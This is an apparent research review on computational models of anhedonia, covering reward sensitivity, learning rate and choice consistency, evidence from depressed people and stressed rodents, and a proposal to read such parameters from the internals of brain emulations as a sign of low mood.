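# Reading the computational parameters of anhedonia from the internals of a brain emulation

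## Anhedonia, learning models and brain emulation

Anhedonia is the loss of interest or pleasure in things that were once rewarding. It is a core symptom of depression and also occurs in schizophrenia and addiction. Psychiatrists usually identify it by asking patients how they feel. Researchers in computational psychiatry instead fit a mathematical model of reward learning to a person's choices and look for signs of anhedonia in the model's parameters. These parameters are estimates, because nobody can measure them directly in a living brain. A brain emulation, a computer model meant to match a particular brain's components and internal causal dynamics, would expose all of its internal variables. It might then be possible to read the parameters directly and use them as a sign of low mood in a being that cannot say how it feels. Mood here means an affective state that outlasts single events.

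### Anhedonia and its usual measures

Robinson and Chase (2017), in *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders*, review the evidence on anhedonia in depression. They describe a common division of it into problems with looking forward to a reward (anticipatory), deciding to pursue it (decisional) and enjoying it once it comes (consummatory). Some researchers add a social form. A measure that suits one form may therefore miss another.

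Researchers usually measure anhedonia in people with questionnaires and interviews. Robinson and Chase accept that these are often statistically reliable, but point out that people tend to give the answer they think the questioner expects and to keep later answers consistent with their first. Anhedonia measured by a laboratory task can also vary independently of the anhedonia the same people report. Oddly, depressed people generally rate sweet tastes as about as pleasant as healthy people do. Either the questionnaires measure something other than the pleasure of the moment, or the taste ratings miss whatever has gone wrong.

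Rats can't answer questionnaires about anhedonia, so the standard substitute is the sucrose preference test. The experimenter gives the animal a bottle of water and a bottle of weak sugar solution, and records how much it drinks from each. Healthy rodents strongly prefer the sugar solution. This preference tends to weaken after weeks of unpredictable mild stress, such as wet bedding or a tilted cage, and researchers take this as a sign of anhedonia.

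Berrio, Hestehave and Kalliokoski (2024), in *Reliability of sucrose preference testing*, pooled 132 studies of stressed rats to test that interpretation. They kept only studies that withheld food or water for six hours or less before the test, because a hungry rat will drink sugar for the calories. This ruled out most of the field, since nearly three quarters of the studies they graphed by length of fasting had deprived the animals for more than twelve hours. Stressed rats did consume less of the sweet solution, and antidepressants reversed the effect, which supports the test. But the effect was only half as large with a calorie-free sweetener. It was also significantly smaller when the measure corrected for body weight (stressed rats gain weight more slowly, and smaller rats drink less). Sucrose was the sweetener in 172 of the 183 experiments, so the comparison between sweeteners rests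 on few cases. Even so, the test seems to measure appetite in part. *Sucrose Preference Test as a Measure of Anhedonic Behavior*, a review of the method, adds that few studies directly compare the state of stressed rodents with that of depressed people.

### What a learning model adds

A reinforcement-learning model is a short set of rules for how an agent learns from reward and punishment and uses what it has learned to make choices. *A primer on the use of computational modelling to investigate affective states* (Neville, Mendl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rat that can visit a trough whenever a light comes on. The amount of sucrose in the trough changes over time, so the rat has to keep revising what it expects.

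Suppose the rat expects two drops and finds four. The prediction error is the difference between what it received and what it expected, here two drops. The rat adds some fraction of that error to its expectation, and that fraction is its learning rate. With a learning rate of one half, it will expect three drops next time; with a rate of one tenth, it will expect 2.2. A high rate helps when the supply shifts quickly and in a regular way, but if the trough delivers drops rarely and at random, a high rate makes the expectation change too much in response to chance.

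Reward sensitivity sets how much a reward of fixed size is worth to the learner, which the example so far has assumed is the same for every rat. If reward sensitivity halves, the four drops of sucrose count as two, which is what the rat expected, so it learns nothing from them. Some models also include a prediction-error gain, which scales the error signal after the brain has computed it. Finally, choice consistency sets how strictly the rat follows its learned values when it chooses between the trough and other options. Animals do not always take the option they value most, because they make mistakes and because they explore.

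Researchers fit such a model by searching for the parameter values under which it would most probably have produced the animal's choices. This is useful for studying anhedonia because a rat that seldom visits the trough may care little for sucrose, may be slow to learn where it is, or may be choosing almost at random, and a count of visits cannot distinguish these explanations. Neville and colleagues describe the promise of modelling as "unmixing". Robinson and Chase add that researchers who use a model must state exactly what they think drives behaviour, and can compare rival answers on the same data. They also suggest that modelling might resolve the puzzle of the sweet tastes, since an anhedonic person may arrive at the same rating as everyone else but take longer, or need more evidence, to get there.

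Verharen, de Jong and colleagues (2023) applied computational models to the sucrose test in *A computational analysis of mouse behavior in the sucrose preference test*. They gave 25 mice twelve hours with the two bottles and recorded every lick. By the end, about 90% of licks were for sucrose, but this preference developed over the session, which suggested that the mice were learning which bottle was which. The researchers compared thirteen models and selected one with a learning rate, a parameter for how the value of the neglected bottle drifts, and a "hedonia parameter", which is the value of sucrose relative to water and is closely related to reward sensitivity. To check that the fitting worked, they made the water bitter with quinine, and the hedonia parameter rose while the others did not change.

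They then used simulations to estimate how much of the variation between mice in choosing sucrose came from hedonia. In a two-hour test, hedonia accounted for 8.3% of the variation, so a short sucrose test largely measures learning. The share was 38.7% in a twelve-hour test, but it never exceeded 9.9% if the experimenter swapped the bottles during the test, as many laboratories do.

Four weeks of mild stress lowered sucrose preference in both male and female mice, but the hedonia parameter fell only in the males, and no parameter changed in the females. A researcher who measured only preference would have called both groups anhedonic. Stress also reduced the total number of licks, which by itself gives a mouse less chance to learn which bottle is sweet.

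Fitting is limited here too. In the simulations, the three parameters together accounted for only about half of the variation in choices, even after 800 choices.

### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "simulation" from "emulation", two terms people often use interchangeably. It follows a 2008 framework by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in which a simulation matches the target system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means. An emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of biological detail.

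They give the example of a large language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but it will most likely make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. An emulation of the writer's brain would either contain the trace of that memory or lack it. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

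Emulation in this sense comes in degrees. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on criteria that include the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, plasticity and neuromodulation. Plasticity is lasting change in the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons, and brains learn through it. Neuromodulation is chemical signalling in which substances such as dopamine adjust the activity of many neurons. The researchers reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the target brain's neurons. They measure faithfulness separately, so a model can qualify as an emulation and still resemble the target brain poorly. Current models, including the fruit fly's, still largely omit neuromodulation.

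For anhedonia, the distinction determines whether reward sensitivity is likely to be readable from the internals. A program that reproduces a depressed person's choices may do so by a mechanism in which nothing corresponds to reward sensitivity. An emulation copies the brain's mechanism, so if some part of the brain implements reward sensitivity, the emulation should have a counterpart to that part. The definition of emulation does not settle whether any one part of the brain implements it.

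### Why distress in an emulation is a concern

Zanichelli and colleagues list the rapid testing of neurological and psychiatric treatments among the reasons people in the field want to build brain emulations. Testing antidepressants this way would presumably require emulations in something like a depressed state, so researchers would have reason to produce that state.

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones, because their moral status is uncertain. The bioethics site BioEdge, in *Great suffering software!*, quotes the working rule, which is to assume that an emulated system "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly. This would rule out any experiment on an emulated mouse that would be cruel to a laboratory mouse. The rule is a precaution that researchers can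 follow without first settling whether software can suffer.

The ethical concerns are more serious for human emulations. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg warns that early brain scans might be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations, which their makers would have a duty to look after. BioEdge also quotes his worry about a growing population of emulation "patients" whom nobody is allowed to switch off or able to cure.

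Sandberg's rule gives keepers a standard of care but does not help them find out how a particular emulation is doing. Someone who looks after real mice can weigh them and watch how they move. An emulated mouse may have a crude virtual body or none, and a damaged human emulation may be unable to speak. Analogy with the original is also least reliable where the scan went wrong, because the emulation may be in a state the original was never in. A measure taken from the emulation's internals would be useful in these cases.

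### The proposal

The nearest precursor is the primer by Neville and colleagues, who want better measures of affect in living animals. Affect is their term for mood-like and emotion-like states, and they stay agnostic about which species feel anything consciously. They recommend fitting computational models to animals' behaviour and using the fitted parameters as measures of affect. If animals could do behavioural tasks repeatedly in their home cages, researchers could track each one over time and notice when its welfare was getting worse. They could then use these measures, alongside weight loss or tumour size, to decide when to end an experiment on humane grounds. Neville and colleagues also suggest looking for links between the parameters and neural activity, such as fluctuations in dopamine.

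Part of their case rests on an experiment by Iigaya and colleagues, who had people make decisions about ambiguous stimuli in either a pleasant or an unpleasant room. A conventional analysis found no difference between the groups, but fitting a model revealed two differences with opposing effects. People in the unpleasant room leaned towards the pessimistic answer, but they also gave more weight to wins than to losses. This result shows the value of fitting models, but it also makes it harder to infer low mood from low reward sensitivity. Neville and colleagues report a similar result in rats, which weighted rewards more heavily than punishers after exposure to unpleasant puffs of air. These manipulations were mild and brief, and their effects are not comparable to depression. Still, they suggest that giving rewards a high weight would not rule out distress.

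The primer identifies only three studies that had applied computational models to animals' judgements of ambiguous stimuli. It also notes that meta-analyses of human patients have reached conflicting conclusions about whether reward sensitivity changes at all.

Budaev, Kristiansen and colleagues (2020), in *Computational animal welfare*, start from the same difficulty, that nobody can observe subjective states directly. They propose building virtual animals with explicit needs, predictions and emotions, and studying wellbeing in them. Such models describe how a brain might work as an algorithm and do not copy the wiring of any particular brain. A programmer defines whatever represents wellbeing in them, so it is easy to find, but it is unclear whether a real brain contains anything similar.

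Reading an emulation would go a step beyond the primer by taking the parameter from the internal variables, with no need to infer it from choices. The proposal depends on three links:

1. The parameter exists inside the emulation. Some identifiable quantity in the running model does the job that reward sensitivity, for instance, does in the equations.
2. An observer can read it, accurately enough to tell an abnormal value from a normal one.
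3. Its value tracks mood, and does not merely follow hunger, tiredness or the demands of the task.

Even a perfect reading of the hedonia parameter can be misleading about mood. When Verharen and colleagues left ordinary food in the cage during the sucrose test, that parameter fell and the others did not. Sugar was worth less to the mice, presumably because they needed the calories less, but there is no reason to think that they were miserable.

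No published study appears to have read any of these parameters from a brain emulation as a sign of mood. The limited evidence on the three links comes from depressed people, stressed animals, partial brain simulations and artificial neural networks.

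## How reward sensitivity, learning rate and prediction-error gain produce anhedonic behaviour

Most learning models of anhedonia are built on three short equations. Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013) used a version of them in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* to reanalyse six experiments, including studies of depression and stress. The equations show how each parameter affects behaviour, and which parameter changes can't be distinguished by observing choices alone.

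### The three equations

Suppose a learner chooses repeatedly between two options. It keeps an expectation, Q, of the reward each option will bring. After each choice it receives a reward r, which is 1 if the option pays out and 0 if it does not. The prediction error is

δ = ρr − Q

where ρ is reward sensitivity. Lowering ρ shrinks the reward in this equation but leaves the existing expectation alone, so a payout that used to be a pleasant surprise may become a disappointment.

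The learner then updates its expectation for the option it chose:

Q ← Q + αδ

Here α is the learning rate, which lies between 0 and 1 (Huys and colleagues write it as ε). When α is 1, the expectation equals the last outcome, and at lower values it is an average of past outcomes that gives the most weight to recent ones. Lowering α makes the learner slower to discover that something is good and slower to notice that it has stopped being good.

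Finally, a "softmax" rule converts the expectations for options A and B into a probability of choosing A:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q_A − Q_B)))

The parameter β measures choice consistency. If β is 0, the learner picks at random, and as β grows, it picks the option with the higher expectation more reliably. Many papers use "temperature", the inverse of β, so a high temperature means erratic choices.

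A learner with a low β can look indifferent to rewards that it has learned about well. Robinson and Chase showed a similar effect by simulating 10,000 gamblers, who each chose 100 times between a certain 50 cents and a 50% chance of a dollar. Gamblers with high temperatures (low β) took the gamble about half the time, whatever their attitude to risk. Erratic choice therefore makes every other parameter harder to estimate.

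### A worked example

Huys and colleagues studied a task in which people saw a cartoon face for a tenth of a second and had to say whether its mouth was short (11.5 millimetres) or long (13 millimetres). Correct answers earned money 75% of the time for one length and 30% for the other. Most people can't always tell the mouths apart, so they come to favour the better-paid answer when unsure. The example here replaces the faces with two options that pay out at those same rates.

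If an option pays out with probability p, its average worth to the learner is ρp. Each update closes, on average, a fraction α of the gap between the expectation and this figure. Starting from zero, the average expectation after n updates is therefore

ρp(1 − (1 − α)^n)

The table uses ρ = 1, α = 0.2 and β = 3 as the normal values and halves one parameter at a time. The choice percentages are calculated from average expectations, but a real learner's expectations would rise after each win and fall after each miss.

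| Change | Expectation for the better option after 5 updates | Expectation once settled | Choice of the better option after 5 updates of each | Choice once settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 71% | 79% |
| Halve ρ | 0.25 | 0.375 | 61% | 66% |
| Halve α | 0.31 | 0.75 | 63% | 79% |
| Halve β | 0.50 | 0.75 | 61% | 66% |
| Halve the gain on all errors | 0.31 | 0.75 | 63% | 79% |
| Halve the gain on positive errors only | 0.29 | 0.60 | 64% | 78% |

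Reward sensitivity (ρ) sets the level that the expectation approaches, and the learning rate (α) sets how fast it gets there. Halving ρ therefore weakens a learner's preference for the better option however long it practises, whereas halving α only delays the normal preference.

Early in learning, however, the insensitive learner and the slow learner are hard to tell apart. After five updates of each option, the insensitive learner picks the better one 61% of the time and the slow learner 63%. The difference becomes clear only after about twenty updates of each, when the figures are 66% and 77%. Verharen and colleagues found much the same problem in mice, where a short sucrose test mostly measured learning. In simulations by Huys and colleagues, lowering either reward sensitivity or learning rate could roughly reproduce the weak preference typical of anhedonic people. When they fitted the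 model to 392 real sessions, the estimates of the two parameters correlated at −0.41, at least partly because a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. Telling the two apart matters because studies have linked anhedonia to both, according to *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning*.

More trials, or a better-designed task, can separate ρ from α. They can't do the same for ρ and β.

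### Reward sensitivity and choice consistency

Once learning has settled, the expectations for the two options are 0.75ρ and 0.30ρ. The softmax rule multiplies their difference by β, which gives 0.45βρ. The learner's choices therefore depend only on the product of β and ρ, so halving either one gives the same 66% rate of choosing the better option. Choices depend only on this product earlier in learning too, if the expectations start at zero, because they are then always proportional to ρ.

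Huys and colleagues left β out of their model because it could substitute exactly for ρ, so insensitivity to reward could "masquerade as over-exploration". They describe their main result as a reduction in reward sensitivity (ρ), while Robinson and Chase describe the same analysis as having found a higher temperature (a lower β). Both descriptions fit the choices equally well. But the two conditions would be very different to live with, because somebody with a low ρ gets little out of rewards, while somebody with a low β may value them as much as anyone and choose erratically.

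Robinson and Chase note that a low β, or high temperature, may also just reflect behaviour that the model has failed to explain. For example, someone who switches options after every loss is following a rule, but a model without that rule may treat many of the switches as noise.

The same problem arises in transport research. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travellers' preferences from the routes they take, notes that rescaling every reward can leave behaviour unchanged if the noise is rescaled to match. Researchers can still estimate how much money people would pay to save an hour, because that is a ratio between two preferences and the unknown scale cancels out. Similarly, choices could reveal that a person has lost interest in food relative to music. But if the person has lost interest in both equally, the ratio stays the same, and the choices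 look like those of somebody who has become less consistent. General anhedonia is therefore harder to detect from choices than a loss of interest in one thing.

### Prediction-error gain

With a prediction-error gain, g, the update rule becomes

Q ← Q + αgδ

Only the product of α and g affects the expectation, so halving g has the same effect as halving α. It slows learning but doesn't change the ceiling, because a scaled-down error still reaches zero at the same point. Reward sensitivity does change the ceiling, because it acts on the reward itself, before the error is calculated. Huys and colleagues use this difference to interpret the role of dopamine. They would expect learning to slow, with no loss of reward sensitivity, if dopamine neurons released less dopamine in each brief burst of activity, because these bursts roughly track δ.

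The brain may still implement g and α separately. Mah, Golden and Constantinople (2024), in *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*, tested whether dopamine carries the prediction error alone or the error already multiplied by the learning rate. These can't be told apart in an animal whose learning rate never changes, so they gave rats a task in which water offers switched without warning between periods of larger and smaller offers. The rats learned faster just after a switch than later. Recordings from 14 of the rats showed that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a reward-related brain area, followed the prediction error but did not change with the learning rate. In this area, at least, something other than the amount of dopamine seems to have adjusted the speed of learning, which the rats' choices alone could not have revealed.

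So far the gain has applied equally to good and bad surprises. If it differs between them, the ceiling moves too. Write g₊ for the gain on positive errors and g₋ for the gain on negative ones. The expectation settles where the average upward push from wins equals the average downward push from misses:

p·g₊(ρ − Q) = (1 − p)·g₋·Q

Solving for Q gives

Q = ρ·p·g₊ / (p·g₊ + (1 − p)·g₋)

Romero Pinto and Uchida (2023), in *Tonic dopamine and biases in value learning*, derive a more general version with an extra term for the gradual decay of synapses. If the two gains are equal, they cancel and Q is ρp, as before. If g₊ is half of g₋, the expectation for the better option settles at 0.60 instead of 0.75, and a researcher who looked only at that expectation might conclude that reward sensitivity had fallen by a fifth. Only the ratio of the gains matters, so doubling g₋ would lower the expectation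 as much as halving g₊. The lower expectation therefore doesn't show whether the learner responds too weakly to better-than-expected outcomes or too strongly to worse-than-expected ones.

The imitation of low ρ is imperfect, though. The expectation for the worse option also falls, from 0.30 to about 0.18, so the gap between the options barely narrows and the learner, though pessimistic about both, still picks the better one 78% of the time.

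This pessimism would show up in a choice between a gamble that pays a full reward 75% of the time and an option that always pays 0.7 of one. A normal learner chooses the gamble 54% of the time. Halving ρ halves the value of both options, and the learner still chooses the gamble 52% of the time. But a learner with half the normal gain on positive errors values the gamble at only 0.60. It values the sure option at the full 0.70, because that option produces no negative errors once the learner knows its value. This learner therefore chooses the gamble only 43% of the time. Choices between rewards with different odds can thus distinguish unequal gains from low reward sensitivity.

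Romero Pinto and Uchida used this to study mice with the opposite bias. In an earlier experiment, researchers had destroyed the habenula, a small brain structure implicated in depression, in five mice and given seven others sham surgery. All the mice learned to associate particular odours with a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reward. Those without a habenula licked more in anticipation of uncertain rewards, and this optimism built up over several sessions. Unequal learning from positive and negative prediction errors could explain the change, while reward sensitivity did not differ between the groups. The experiment was small, but the gradual build-up also suggests that the bias came from learning.

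Two separate mechanisms could make learning from positive and negative prediction errors unequal. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* distinguishes how steeply a neuron's firing scales with each kind of error from how quickly each kind changes the learned value. Either asymmetry can exist without the other, so unequal firing would not by itself show that learning is unequal.

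### Other causes of the same behaviour

Huys and Browning (2021), in *A Computational View on the Nature of Reward and Value in Anhedonia*, argue that most computational accounts describe anhedonia without explaining why it arises. They illustrate possible causes with people who turn down a party for different reasons. One woman did not enjoy the last party (low reward value). A man enjoyed it but found it exhausting (high effort cost). Another woman unexpectedly enjoyed it but still expects not to enjoy the next one (low learning rate).

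Several parameters outside the three equations can have this effect:

- Punishment learning rate. Some models let the learner update at a different speed after painful outcomes. Take an option that brings a gain of 1 three times in four and a loss of 1 otherwise. Its average value is 0.5, but a learner who updates twice as fast after losses will come to value it at only 0.2.
- Effort cost. The learner subtracts a cost from the reward before deciding whether to act. When the alternative is to do nothing, halving ρ has exactly the same effect on choices as doubling the effort cost and halving β.
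- Pavlovian bias. People and animals tend to approach whatever predicts reward and to hold back from whatever predicts punishment, even when this is the wrong thing to do. Robinson and Chase describe a model that adds a share of the value of the whole situation to the value of acting. If this share shrinks, the learner will act less often in promising situations, although it has learned the same things about its actions.
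- Starting expectation. With a β of 3, a learner who begins by valuing parties at −1 and staying at home at 0 will go to only about one party in twenty, and so has few chances to find out that it was wrong. Starting expectations also fade slowly when α is low. After five updates, a third of the original expectation remains if α is 0.2, but 59% remains if α is 0.1. *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* concerns a related difficulty, which is that the starting expectation can mask or distort an estimate of how unequally someone learns from good and bad outcomes.

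Rewards can be worth less to a person even when the brain responds to them normally. Huys and Browning consider a theory in which a reward is worth however much it reduces the distance between a person's present state and a state in which all their needs are met. For someone who is three units short of company but content at work, a party that supplies one unit of company reduces the distance from 3 to 2, so it is worth 1. If the same person is also four units short of what they need at work, the party reduces the distance only from 5 to about 4.47, so it is worth 0.53. The simple equations leave out needs at work, so a researcher who fitted them to this person's choices could find that ρ had fallen by nearly half.

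## What fitted parameters show in depressed people and stressed animals

If anhedonia lowers reward sensitivity, people who report more of it should have lower fitted values of ρ. Huys and colleagues found this in 2013, but later evidence has been mixed. Some researchers have linked anhedonia to slower learning or less consistent choice, and others have found no difference.

### Evidence for lower reward sensitivity

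Huys and colleagues pooled six experiments, covering 313 people, that all used the cartoon-mouth task (known to researchers as the probabilistic reward task). Three experiments dealt with depression, and the others with bipolar disorder, the threat of an electric shock and a dopamine drug. Among the 255 participants with a full set of questionnaires, those who scored higher for "anhedonic depression" had lower ρ (p = 0.005 after correction for multiple tests). However, a second anhedonia scale, taken from a standard depression questionnaire, was not associated with ρ. No questionnaire score was associated with α.

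Estimates of ρ and α partly compensate for each other, so the researchers checked whether the link to ρ could be an artefact of fitting. They simulated the full set of sessions 70 times with the fitted model and repeated the analysis on each simulated set. The median p-value was 0.04 for ρ and 0.71 for α, so the link to ρ seems to be more than an artefact. But half of the simulated repeats gave a p-value above 0.04, so an exact repeat of the study could easily fail to find the link.

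Huys and colleagues also compared groups, using one model in which the groups differed in ρ and another in which they differed in α. For depressed patients against controls, and for the most anhedonic fifth of participants against the least, the data strongly favoured the ρ model over the α model. But neither did much better than a model in which the groups did not differ. The Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one model accounts for the data than another, were all 3 or less. So if depressed people differ from others in one of these parameters, it is more likely to be ρ, but the evidence that they differ is weak. Huys and colleagues think this test may have been too strict.

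In the drug experiment, 24 healthy volunteers took either a placebo or 0.5 mg of pramipexole, and the drug seemed to lower α rather than ρ. Pramipexole stimulates dopamine receptors, but researchers think such a low dose reduces the brief bursts of dopamine that follow unexpected rewards. The result would fit a lower prediction-error gain, which has the same effect on choices as a lower α. The experiment needs repeating in a larger group.

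People who had recovered from depression did not clearly differ in ρ or α from people who had never had it. Huys and colleagues infer that these parameters reflect a person's current state rather than a lasting trait, as a sign of low mood would need to. But their method barely detected a difference in people who were depressed at the time, so the lack of a clear difference after recovery is only weak evidence for this inference.

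Two other studies report similar findings. In *Major Depression Impairs the Use of Reward Values for Decision-Making*, depressed people relied less on their own estimates of value when choosing, and remembered the rewards they had seen less well. *Depression is associated with reduced outcome sensitivity* reports lower sensitivity to outcomes in a task where wins and losses varied in size. It also treats low sensitivity and erratic choice as equivalent explanations of earlier findings, so this evidence does not separate ρ from β.

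### Evidence for slower learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change* (Brown, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) tested 69 people with depression and 32 without. Participants chose repeatedly between two symbols, one of which brought the larger of two rewards 75% of the time. In other blocks every outcome was a loss, and participants had to find the symbol that usually brought the smaller loss. The fitted model had a learning rate, an "outcome sensitivity" that sets how much more a large outcome counts than a small one, and a shift that makes all outcomes seem better or worse.

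Among the depressed participants, those with more anhedonia had a lower learning rate for rewards. They also had higher outcome sensitivity, the reverse of what Huys and colleagues found.

The average effect for the learning rate is printed as −0.14, which lies outside its own 95% interval of −0.12 to −0.03. Two other learning-rate effects in the paper also lie outside their intervals, but none of the sensitivity effects do, so the averages and intervals for learning rates may be on different scales. The main effect is clearly negative, but its size is uncertain.

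A larger problem is that both links disappeared when the researchers included the 32 people without depression, who had very little anhedonia. If anhedonia slows learning in general, adding them should have strengthened the link. The learning rate did not differ between depressed and healthy people overall, so the researchers could not have used it alone to tell who was depressed.

A lower α combined with a higher ρ also calls for caution, because a fitting procedure that fails to separate the two parameters produces the same pattern. Brown and colleagues report that their method could estimate the parameters independently, which makes this explanation less likely.

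The study's most useful evidence comes from 28 of the depressed participants, who repeated the task after a 12-week course of cognitive behavioural therapy. People whose symptoms improved more showed a larger rise in their learning rate for rewards. This suggests that the learning rate may track changes in one person's condition even if it can't distinguish depressed people from healthy ones. But the result only just passed the researchers' threshold (the 90% interval started at 0.001), and the study had no untreated group of depressed people for comparison.

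### Pooling 27 studies

*Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* (Pike and Robinson, 2022) combined 27 studies with 3,085 participants, 1,242 of them patients. Its two analyses of the data gave conflicting results.

They first did a conventional meta-analysis, which averages the differences each study reported. Patients' β was 0.215 standard deviations lower than controls'. No learning rate differed significantly. But the 27 studies used different tasks and models, and no parameter appeared in all of them. Only 19 estimated β, and only 14 estimated separate learning rates for reward and punishment.

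Pike and Robinson therefore devised a method that puts all the studies on a common footing:

1. Take the best model from each study, with the parameter values it gave for each participant.
2. Use them to simulate the choices that each participant would have made in five new tasks, the same five for everybody.
3. Fit one common set of learning models to all the simulated choices.
4. Average each parameter across those models, giving more weight to the models that fit better.
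5. Compare the patients' averages with the controls'.

This time the patients' learning rate for punishments was 0.107 standard deviations higher than the controls', and their β was almost the same (a difference of 0.003). The researchers conclude that patients are too quick to change their behaviour after something bad happens, and tentatively suggest that this matters more than how much they like or dislike outcomes.

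The 95% interval for the punishment learning rate runs from 0.107 to 0.108, which is far too narrow for a study of 3,085 people. Even perfect measurement of that many participants would give an interval of about 0.04 to 0.18. The published interval is narrower because the method counts simulated data as if they were new people. Each analysis had about 15 million data points, or roughly 5,000 for every real participant. Pike and Robinson ran four such analyses with different fitting methods and pooled them as though they were independent, although all four used the same simulated choices. About 60 million independent observations would give an interval that narrow, but simulating the same person thousands of times adds no information about how patients differ from controls.

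The finding has other weaknesses. In the 14 studies that had estimated a punishment learning rate directly, patients' rates were slightly but not significantly lower than controls'. In the other 13, the new estimate depends on differences in other parameters. The method also assumes that a model fitted to somebody's choices in one task can predict their choices in another, which Pike and Robinson admit is unlikely to be quite true. In their favour, their simulations suggest the method generally underestimates differences.

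Their failure to find a difference in sensitivity is also weaker evidence than it looks. The method was worse at recovering differences in sensitivity than in learning rates, and the difference in β grew when they accounted for study quality. The patients had a range of mood and anxiety disorders, and many may not have been anhedonic.

Even if the difference in punishment learning is real, it is too small to be very informative about an individual. A randomly chosen patient would have a higher learning rate than a randomly chosen control about 53% of the time. The equivalent figure for the difference in β from the conventional analysis is 56%. Nobody could therefore infer a mood disorder from one of these values, however accurately they read it from an emulation.

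### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Ramaswamy, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task*, expected to find low reward sensitivity. They screened 1,000 people online and selected two extreme groups, 111 who scored high for anhedonia on two questionnaires and 95 who scored low. Participants chose among three options, each with separate chances of giving a win token and a loss token, and these chances drifted over time. Because wins and losses varied separately, the researchers could estimate a learning rate and a sensitivity for each.

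None of the four parameters differed between the groups, and Bayes factors of 3.4 to 6 gave moderate evidence for no difference. Average reward sensitivity was slightly higher in the anhedonic group (5.89 against 5.53). Poor fitting is unlikely to explain the result for reward sensitivity, because the method recovered known values very well from simulated players. The test statistic implies a 95% interval for the difference in reward sensitivity from about 0.17 standard deviations lower in the anhedonic group to 0.38 higher, so a large reduction is unlikely in this task, though a small one remains possible.

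*Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning* describes an experiment with 155 people aged 16 to 25, most of whom had no diagnosis of depression. In one block, participants had to learn which of two shapes usually led to a photograph of a puppy (the large reward) instead of an adult dog (the small one). In another, they had to learn which shape usually required 35 key presses instead of 60. Participants who reported enjoying things less at the time chose more erratically in both blocks, but their learning rates did not differ. The correlations were only about 0.16, and neither survived correction for multiple tests.

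Asking the participants directly worked better. Those who looked forward to pleasures less also reported liking and wanting the puppy pictures less, with correlations of about 0.31 that remained significant after correction.

*Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making in Depression in Adolescents and Young Adults* (Cheng, Moser and colleagues, 2025) also used the cartoon-mouth task, with 726 people aged 13 to 31. *Using Drift Diffusion and RL Models to Disentangle Effects of Depression* (Dillon, Belleau and colleagues, 2024) had already analysed this task with both a learning model and a drift-diffusion model. A drift-diffusion model treats a decision as noisy evidence building up until it reaches the threshold for one of two answers. It accounts for response times, which ordinary learning models ignore, but it includes no learning.

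Cheng and colleagues combined learning and evidence accumulation in one model. In their model, the learned values of the two answers can move the starting point of a decision, so that the person leans towards the better-paid answer before the mouth appears, and can also change how fast evidence builds up. Learned values moved the starting point less in people with a depressive disorder than in people with no psychiatric history (p = 0.01). Learning rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

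This looks like low reward sensitivity, because rewards had less effect on choice. But a lower ρ should weaken both effects of learned value, and the effect on the build-up of evidence showed no significant difference. Anhedonia correlated instead with a slower build-up of evidence, regardless of what the person had learned about rewards. That correlation was −0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation between people. Neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for the nine measures that the researchers tested.

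Duda, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *Anhedonia and Anxious Arousal Are Associated With Distinct Expectations*, studied people's beliefs about how changeable the world is, which ordinary learning models leave out. They recruited 287 adults online and analysed data from 223 of them. Participants chose among three decks of cards with different chances of winning points, and the best deck occasionally changed without warning. In a second version, participants tried to avoid losing points.

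People with more anhedonia started with a lower expectation of change in both versions (p = 0.004). Someone who expects little change has reason to dismiss a surprising outcome as chance and keep their old expectations, so an anhedonic person might discount a pleasant surprise. In an ordinary learning model fitted to the same choices, neither the learning rate nor β was associated with any symptom. The standard parameters may therefore miss a belief relevant to anhedonia, although the fitting procedure recovered this belief only moderately well from simulated data.

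### Stressed and medicated rodents

Researchers will probably emulate animals before people, so it matters whether these parameters change in stressed rodents, but few studies have checked. Verharen and colleagues found that mild stress lowered the hedonia parameter in male mice but not in females.

*Sex-dependent effects of early life stress on reinforcement learning* describes an experiment in which researchers separated some rat pups from their mothers and later stressed the rats as adults. Neither kind of stress significantly changed β or the learning rate after rewards. Adult stress did lower the learning rate after unrewarded choices, but only in males that had stayed with their mothers. This decrease is roughly the opposite of what Pike and Robinson inferred about human patients.

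Bielawski, Drapała and colleagues (2022), in *Trauma Disrupts Reinforcement Learning in Rats*, exposed ten male rats to the smell of bobcat urine for 12 days. The exposed rats became worse than ten controls at learning which of two images on a touchscreen brought a sweet drink. The researchers did not fit a learning model because they had too little data, with only 20 choices per rat each day. Without a fitted model, it is unclear whether the exposed rats were less sensitive to reward, slower to learn or more erratic in their choices. These rats still worked voluntarily for the drink, and Bielawski and colleagues do not regard them as fully anhedonic. Stress may therefore impair reward learning without causing full anhedonia.

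If a parameter tracks low mood, effective antidepressants should move it back towards normal. Wilkinson, Grogan and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of conventional and rapid-acting antidepressants*, gave five antidepressants to 12 rats. The rats chose between two sides of a touchscreen. One side gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the sides swapped once a rat had chosen the better one eight times in a row. Ketamine, a fast-acting antidepressant, lowered the learning rate. Reboxetine, a conventional one, led the rats to use a less effective strategy.

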